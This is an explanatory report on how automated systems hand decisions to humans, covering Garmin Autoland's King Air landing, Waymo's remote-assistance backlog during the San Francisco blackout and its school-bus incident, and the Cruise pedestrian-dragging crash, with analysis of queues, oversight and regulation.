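Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one had already flown lower with it. If the system prevents 98% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many near-collisions for riskier flying to bring deaths back to their previous level.

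## The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, a system for small private and business aircraft, takes over for the rest of the flight, whereas Auto GCAS flies a fighter for only a few seconds. Autoland was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before the jet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the system had been used in only one recorded emergency. On that flight, in December 2025, a computer voice announced that the pilot was incapacitated, although there were two healthy pilots in the cockpit.

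### What Autoland does

Once engaged, Autoland uses the autopilot and an automatic throttle to hold the aircraft level, or to climb if there is high ground nearby. It selects an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) based on weather, wind, fuel and runway length, giving priority to airports with a control tower. It flies there around mountains and bad weather, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The aircraft is then in a safe state but blocks the runway.

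The system also transmits an emergency code and a spoken mayday call. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, announces the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes to landing, and begins to turn. It does not follow controllers' instructions, look out for other aircraft or check whether a runway is closed. If it loses the satellite-navigation signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

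Autoland can start in three ways:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button.
2. The system judges that the pilot is not responding. After erratic flying, for example, it levels the aircraft, checks for a response and engages if there is none.
3. A loss of cabin pressure sets off an automatic emergency descent, and nobody responds to a check afterwards.

Autoland allows two minutes for cancellation when it starts automatically and at most ten seconds when someone presses its button, according to IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers. Pilots can also take over at any later time by disconnecting the autopilot. They therefore have a veto, and the system treats a lack of response from the pilot as a sign of incapacity.

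### The flight from Aspen

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres) and that the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reconstructs the rest from tracking data and radio recordings.

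The King Air turned north-east and descended to 18,000 feet. By 2:05 p.m. it was about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and the tower was already keeping other aircraft away. About six minutes later, a computer voice on the tower's frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft descended in a wide circle and landed at about 2:20, roughly ten minutes earlier than announced, if these times are right. The controller had cleared it for "any runway" but got no reply. The pilots climbed out with their bags while the propellers were still turning, and neither needed treatment.

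Listeners to the tower frequency heard nothing from the pilots, who had spoken on the emergency frequency. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a pilot flying nearby who heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. Another pilot recorded one of the crew saying that they could use only that frequency, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. Someone else then explained over the radio that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to switch frequencies.

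### Did the pilots start it?

Early reports disagreed about what had happened. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported the computer's message as fact. The headline of the site's follow-up, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* (Ryan), suggests that the pilots switched the system on, but the article says that Autoland engaged automatically and the pilots let it continue. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, gave the same account. *He Says, She Says* (Casey and Casey), a debate between two King Air instructors, also states that nobody pushed the button.

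Autoland therefore almost certainly started itself, and the pilots chose not to cancel it. The evidence comes mainly from the company, which has an interest in how people judge its crew. If the system worked as the FAA describes, it engaged only because nobody responded to the check after the emergency descent. The pilots may have missed the check while they dealt with their masks and the pressure failure, or they may have deliberately let the two minutes run out. Townsley's statement doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't separate the descent from the start of Autoland.

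The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, said only that it was collecting information to see whether the event met its criteria, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published findings.

Garmin called the flight the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which does not rule out earlier partial uses. IFATCA describes one from September 2024, when an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas. Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot then landed the jet.

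### All or nothing

Townsley gave several reasons for leaving the system engaged: cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of Garmin's emergency systems. Cloud and ice make flying by hand harder, and a pilot who doesn't have to fly has more attention for finding a fault. But these are reasons to use some kind of autopilot, and the pilots could have cancelled Autoland and set up the King Air's ordinary one.

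The all-or-nothing design explains more, because cancelling Autoland to regain the use of one radio frequency also meant giving up the automatic route, descent and landing. The pilots would then have had to program or fly each of these themselves. The Cirrus incident suggests that Autoland can start again after it stops, so cancelling may have been less final than it seemed, but the pilots may not have known that.

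The most obvious form of partial help that Autoland lacked was letting pilots choose any radio frequency. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company designed the system to work if the pilots "were able to do nothing". Garmin expected frightened passengers to start the system, so it gave them a touchscreen for calling controllers that keeps their hands away from the flight controls. Garmin spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want.

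The pilots also could not have Autoland fly the plane while controllers directed the route. Autoland cannot break off a bad landing, because its software does not include a go-around (climbing away for another attempt). It also does not leave the runway after landing.

Some automatic systems only bring the aircraft down to a safer altitude and do not land it. The Airbus A350 has one that acts if the crew does not react within 15 seconds of a pressure alert. Garmin's emergency descent gives the same limited help if the pilots respond before Autoland activates. The King Air's crew therefore had the option of an automatic descent without an automatic landing until the two minutes ran out.

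Townsley's reasons also became weaker as the flight went on. By the time the King Air was circling near the airport, it had crossed the mountains and was descending into air the pilots could breathe without masks. They still did not know why the pressure had failed, but they could have cancelled Autoland, told the tower they were well, and cleared the runway after landing. But Autoland was working, and taking over late in an approach has its own risks.

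### A prudent choice or a failure to take command?

Joe Casey, one of the two instructors, has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises. In his experience, the pilots who do best put on their oxygen masks, take the controls and start descending before they turn to the automation. Those who do worst go straight to the buttons and often press the wrong ones. He thinks the King Air's pilots monitored the flight properly, and he does not accuse them of breaking any rule. But he doubts the flight needed saving, and he worries that other pilots will learn to push buttons instead of flying.

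Deanna Casey, the other instructor, defends the decision as one of several acceptable ones. The pilots had to choose quickly in a noisy, frightening cockpit, and they used an installed safety system that was already running. But she would probably have cancelled Autoland herself and expects future training to recommend that. The two instructors therefore disagree more about whether anyone should criticise this crew than about what a pilot should do next time.

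Other pilots went further in comments on the news reports. One commenter on Ryan's article argued that a crew flying by hand could have turned west towards lower ground. Autoland instead kept the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed a mountain range. If a mask had failed during that time, the pilot wearing it could soon have become confused. In a comment on Niles's article, *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*, a defender of the crew replied that withdrawing a declared emergency can also cause confusion, especially if the fault then returns.

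The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Pilots who deployed the parachute when they might have landed without it faced similar criticism, but Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives. The comparison supports using a safety system early. It is less helpful for deciding whether to keep using the system, because a pilot can cancel Autoland at any moment but can't undo a parachute deployment.

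It is unclear whether the rules allowed the crew to use Autoland. The flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA says that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it. Buffalo River relied on another rule, which lets the pilot in command deviate from any regulation to the extent an emergency requires. The pilots disagree about whether this emergency required a deviation.

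The limit in the manual has a technical basis. Regulators certified Autoland on the assumption that nobody on board could fly, so Garmin did not have to match the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three copies of key equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland crashes on one landing in 1,000. If the only pilot is unconscious, using it raises the chance of survival from almost zero to 99.9%. But if two healthy pilots with a pressure failure would crash only once in 20,000 flights, letting Autoland land unmonitored would be twenty times as dangerous as landing the plane themselves. They would have to monitor it and prevent 95% of its crashes to be as safe as they would be flying by hand.

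Good supervision requires knowing how the system can fail. The manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot go around, and The Air Current found it unclear whether any company had formal training for pilots who monitor it. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, a crew waiting for Autoland to climb away might have had only seconds to take over, about as long as drivers need in much simpler situations. The King Air's crew was ready to resume control, according to Townsley, but they would also have needed to know when to do it.

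### What the false message did

Autoland had no direct evidence that the pilots were incapacitated. It inferred this from the pressure loss and the lack of a response, much as Patriot's computer treated a missing radio reply as a sign of an enemy. The FAA's overview describes the system as a response to "suspected" incapacitation, but the broadcast does not include that word.

The controllers had no good reason to doubt the broadcast. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, told them to treat such a broadcast as an emergency and warned that their own calls might go unanswered. On 20 December the pilots were silent on the tower's frequency, which was consistent with the message. They did speak on the emergency frequency, and what they said was inconsistent with it, but IFATCA notes that controllers in many sectors around the world are not required, or even able,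 to listen to that frequency.

An accurate message would not have reduced disruption at the airport much before the landing. Controllers have to clear a path for any aircraft that does not follow instructions and cannot detect traffic, whether or not its pilots are awake. The message might have helped more afterwards, because rescue crews would have known not to expect an unconscious pilot. The tower expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes while they responded. A broadcast of "pilot not responding" would at least have described what the system had detected. It would have become misleading once the pilots started talking, so pilots would need a way to correct it without switching off Autoland.

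A commenter on Niles's article called the announcement "essentially a false report" by the crew. That seems too harsh, since the pilots did not compose it and tried to explain themselves on the one frequency they had. They could have stopped the broadcasts only by cancelling Autoland. A more serious danger is that controllers who have learned of one false announcement may hesitate to act on a true one.

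Under US rules, the pilot in command has final authority over a flight and is responsible for it. The Air Current concludes that people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had gone wrong, even if the pilots lacked the information to supervise the system. Yet tower controllers and the pilots of other aircraft were acting on a message that no capable pilot was in command.

Responsibility on the ground is also unclear. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be held accountable if an automatic emergency system brings two aircraft too close together, because controllers lack proper training and manufacturers follow no common standard. IFATCA sits on the advisory board of SOLO, a European research project on automatic landings after a pilot is incapacitated. The board has asked who would be responsible for keeping other aircraft clear during such a landing, but has not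 reached a definite answer.

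## Driverless taxis that ask a person what to do

Unlike Garmin Autoland, a driverless taxi takes advice from people outside the vehicle. When its software is unsure, the car sends a question to a distant office, where a person looks at pictures from its cameras and replies. This request arrangement can fail if too many cars send questions at once or if the person gives a wrong answer. Both have happened to Waymo, a sister company of Google and the leading US robotaxi company. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the day the King Air landed itself, Waymo's cars sent questions faster than its staff could answer them. Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a wrong answer.

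### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while its computer keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person drives. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the engineer Philip Koopman, takes these definitions from an industry consortium. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likens its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. It makes this comparison in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of several company letters to US senator Edward Markey.

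Waymo's letter to the senator describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The software meets something ambiguous and sends a question to a pool of remote assistance agents.
2. The question goes to a free agent with the right training.
3. The agent answers it or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
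5. The agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

The software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent to reply. Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, and that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In one of the company's videos, an agent suggests a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross.

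At other companies, the car proposes a plan for a person to approve. A Motional car stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or replace it, for instance with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. Better software has since cut that share to about 6%.

Nobody expects a remote agent to prevent a collision, because even a few seconds is too long to wait for a response. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked without help and stopped almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

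Some companies allow remote driving. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). Waymo has a tool with which specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote driving.

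The boundary between the two methods is less clear than the definitions suggest. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. The agent never touches the controls, but the answer may determine whether the car enters the junction. Agents avoid the hours of uneventful monitoring that worried Bainbridge, but they join each situation after it has begun.

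### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each car stops and then goes in turn. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm that crossing was safe. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, agents fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

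Videos showed cars stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights blinking. One resident found five at the junction outside his home, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that Waymos were blocking some emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

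Before Waymo gave this explanation, experts told Axios that they suspected the blackout had cut the mobile link between the cars and the agents. In its account, Waymo neither mentioned lost connections nor ruled them out. It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from the early days of the service, which had worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of the fleet. The company's main remedy was a software update that alerts cars to regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for firefighters and police.

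Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software. The company could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

Koopman and Waymo disagree more about what the company should have done that afternoon than about the cause. Koopman's criticism seems fair. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could presumably see the backlog growing. It could have decided beforehand how long the queue could get before it pulled cars off the road, much as launch companies set a rocket's limits before the flight. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, pointed out that California often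 loses power, so an outage was not hard to foresee.

### How a queue gets out of control

A queue of requests stays manageable only while agents can answer at least as fast as new requests arrive:

capacity = number of agents ÷ time per request

growth of the backlog = arrival rate − capacity

As an invented example, suppose 20 agents answer questions about traffic lights and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal afternoon 24 requests arrive each minute, and in a blackout 50 do.

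| | Normal afternoon | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving per minute | 24 | 50 |
| Capacity per minute | 40 | 40 |
| Backlog after 30 minutes | Almost none | 300 |
| Backlog after an hour | Almost none | 600 |
| Wait for a car that asks after an hour | Almost none | 15 minutes |

If normal requests arrive at random and answering times vary as they usually do in queueing models, only about one request in 40 has to wait. At 39 requests a minute, just under capacity, the average wait is still only about 50 seconds. Above 40 a minute, the backlog and the average wait keep growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate, however small the excess.

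In a real city the backlog eventually grows more slowly, because a car stuck at one junction can't reach another and send a new request, but by then the stuck cars are themselves the emergency. When the blackout ends and requests fall back to 24 a minute, the agents still need about 37 more minutes to clear a backlog of 600.

Congestion can also reduce the agents' capacity. If a junction full of stalled cars is harder to judge and each answer takes 45 seconds, the 20 agents can handle fewer than 27 requests a minute, and the backlog grows more than twice as fast. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes a related danger he has seen across the industry, where companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can suffer spiralling delays beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An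 agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that cannot move until somebody frees the car in front.

Waymo's published figures do not fully explain the backlog. If its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals over five hours and asked about every one, they sent about 23 requests a minute. Waymo had around 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents could have answered 140 a minute. Some would have been busy with other cities, and the 7,000 figure excludes junctions that cars failed to cross. Even so, the gap suggests that the requests came in a short burst, few agents had the right training, or something else slowed the answers, but Waymo has not published enough to show which.

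In the invented example, the agents could keep up if six more were hired or if an update halved the number of questions. Waymo chose to reduce the questions, which costs less and still works if the mobile network fails. But the cars then cross more junctions without asking, including some where an agent would have told them to wait.

### Where a car waits

Unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, a taxi that waits in a traffic lane gets in other people's way. Stopping can also injure people, as happened in 2023 when a Cruise taxi tried to pull over. A taxi that asks a person what to do therefore needs a safe place to wait for the answer.

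Waymo classes its system as level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, a car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith says that a car which simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. For four years he has pressed for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. The label matters because companies rely on it when they argue that a slow or missing answer is harmless. Aurora, for example, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, by pulling off the freeway if necessary. This works for one truck with a clear shoulder beside it, but at a gridlocked junction there may be nowhere to pull over.

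### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus from either direction must stop if it is showing its red lights or stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws largely on video to reconstruct an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

A westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the other direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. The agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. There was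 no crash.

The software had already stopped the car, which would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. Its request to the agent led it to break the law instead. By Baum and Laux's definition, the agent was in the loop for that decision.

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions and refuses unsafe paths. These assurances are believable for paths, because a car can compare a path with what its sensors detect, as in the video with the cyclist. An answer about a fact is harder to check, because the car asks when its software cannot determine the fact with confidence. As far as the NTSB's account shows, nobody was in front of the car in Austin, so a check for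 obstacles would not have stopped the car.

The software could still have given less weight to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it was 90% sure it was looking at a school bus with active signals, and that agents get such questions wrong one time in 50. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high when children may be crossing and the taxi would lose only a minute or two by waiting. If a second agent independently answered "No" as well, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake, and routine second opinions would double the load on agents in a blackout. It might be better to ask for them only when a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

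Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, the company explained that its cars had stopped for buses and then driven on too early. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour had caused it to treat the car as blocking the bus and to move the car out of the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The report does not mention remote agents. The car in Austin passed its bus two months after the update because of a human's answer, so fixing the software's reasoning could not have been enough.

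The incidents continued after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo called the repair complete. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have recorded six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras for this purpose, while reports from Atlanta have relied on people who happened to be watching.

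Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses from the start. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning, so human drivers did not set a high standard there. Koopman is more persuasive about what Waymo could have done while it looked for a repair. The school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads during bus hours, and it refused.

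The NTSB appears not to have published final findings. Its account of the January case is still marked preliminary, and it has also been examining another case in Austin, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months. Until it ends, nobody outside it will know what the agent saw on the screen or how long they looked.

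### What one senator's inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how they use remote staff. His office released the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* at the end of March, when Axios covered them in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The report is the work of one senator who wants stricter rules, and no congressional committee or regulator has adopted its conclusions. Most of its facts come from the companies.

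None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their cars. The senator's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. May Mobility replied that the figures are confidential and that comparisons could mislead without a common way of counting. Waymo called the raw number immaterial, saying that its software resolves most requests on its own and that the rate per mile has fallen.

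Ranking companies by how often their cars ask for help would be a poor guide to safety, because a car that asks too often may be safer than one that asks too rarely. But cities need to know how many requests a company can answer at once and how many it expects in a disaster. A company could publish both numbers without revealing much about its software.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The senator's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, since traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it vets every agent's driving history and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as the aftermath of a collision. The school bus case does little to support the senator's concern, because the agent who answered "No" was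 in Michigan.

The office also compared how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres, can make remote driving dangerous. But remote driving requires a person to control the car in real time over the link, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When the car is stationary and the agent needs several seconds to look and think, the extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines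 hardly matters. The delay cannot easily explain the wrong answer in Austin either, since the stop arms were out before the car asked and were still out afterwards.

The senator had also asked how long a car waits before a person starts work on its request. That wait was the delay that mattered during the blackout, and the millisecond figures in the table don't include it. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, and an average over a year can be that short even if cars waited much longer during an afternoon of gridlock.

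Working conditions vary as well. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers any of this. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on where agents are located, their qualifications, signal delays and reporting.

### What the law requires

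German law defines the remote person's role more closely. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

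Under the German procedure, the car asks a person for approval when a traffic rule prevents it from proceeding. In Austin, the car would have had to propose driving past a stopped school bus and wait for permission. A person may be less likely to approve that proposal than to misjudge a question about signals, because the proposal makes the consequence clear. But the procedure would help only if the software detected that it was about to break a rule, and in Austin the software was uncertain whether it was.

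In the United States, the states have acted first. Texas is introducing licences for driverless fleets, emergency response plans and closer oversight after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A response plan could address what went wrong in San Francisco if it covers a citywide loss of power or mobile service.

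Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site, said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving there, and restricted its freeway driving elsewhere too.

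On 20 November Waymo issued another recall. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes it as covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, as San Francisco's police had to during the blackout. An officer in the road also tells the car what to do, but the car has not requested the instruction, which does not go through the company's agents. The software has to recognise the instruction and judge whether the person giving it has the authority to overrule a red light.

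## The Cruise crash of 2023: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Unlike the Waymo car in Austin, which waited for an answer before it passed the school bus, the taxi moved before anyone could reply to its request for help.

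Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and the published version has many redactions, but the timings come from the taxi's recordings.

### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

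At 9.29 p.m. the empty taxi and the Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event | Taxi's speed, mph (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
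| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 (9) |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 (28) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact | 18.4 (30) |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 (31) |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her | 18.6 (30) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops | 0 |
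| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over | up to 7.7 (12) |
| 5.8 s | The software detects an apparent fault and begins to stop the taxi | – |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, so software that treated a collision in the next lane as a danger would have had about two seconds to command braking. Exponent nevertheless suggests in its summary that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. The claim is more plausible for human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

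Koopman (2024) adds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still walking through its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing.

### How the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact

The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route, not with each other.

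After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi braked because the software detected "occupied space" ahead, which its designers had programmed it to treat as a possible person.

A separate collision-detection system then had to choose a response. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Sensors registered contact with the outside of the taxi.
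2. The system looked up where nearby objects had been just before the contact.
3. From this it inferred whether the impact was at the front, rear or side.
4. It ranked the severity, using the place of impact, the type of object and other data.
5. The ranking determined the response, such as an emergency stop or a stop in the outermost lane.

The second step failed because the taxi's laser scanners could hardly detect a person so close to the bumper. Just before impact, they detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed the pedestrian beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one. As a result, it chose to pull into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

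The system would have needed her location to choose differently. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the choice, because the system already treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. An error in the taxi's digital map also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. With a correct map, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was.

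The taxi had other evidence of what had happened. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The anti-lock brakes had also activated when the wheel ran over her. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The taxi stopped after 20 feet only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

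### What remote staff could have done

Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, did not watch the taxis continuously and intervened only when a taxi sent a request. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that this taxi did send one, but its software began the pull-over without waiting for guidance. Although the taxi could ask staff for help, Cruise had in effect delegated this decision to the software in advance.

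According to Koopman's reading of the investigation, staff connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact. Notes from Cruise's own interviews about a week later record that one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and that another saw that the taxi "was already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either of them.

Luu, a programmer who published notes on the investigation, reproduces messages between Cruise's managers that conflict on whether the taxi moved before the remote connection or during the first remote session. The order hardly affects what anyone could have done, because a person who connected at five seconds had only 0.8 seconds before the software began to stop the taxi anyway. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control, and a remote stop after that delay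 would have come about one second before the taxi came to rest. To prevent the dragging altogether, someone would have had to understand the collision and send a command within 1.83 seconds of it.

Remote staff could still have called an ambulance, but there is no sign that they did. A bystander phoned the emergency services about two minutes after the crash.

### The minimal risk condition

The car industry calls a safe state a minimal risk condition. California defines it as a low-risk condition that a driverless vehicle "automatically resorts to" when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not take over on request. Cruise's taxis could also try to reach one after a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* explains that in many cases they would pull over out of traffic, and in others they would stay where they were. Cruise's engineers had already written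 the rule for choosing between the two.

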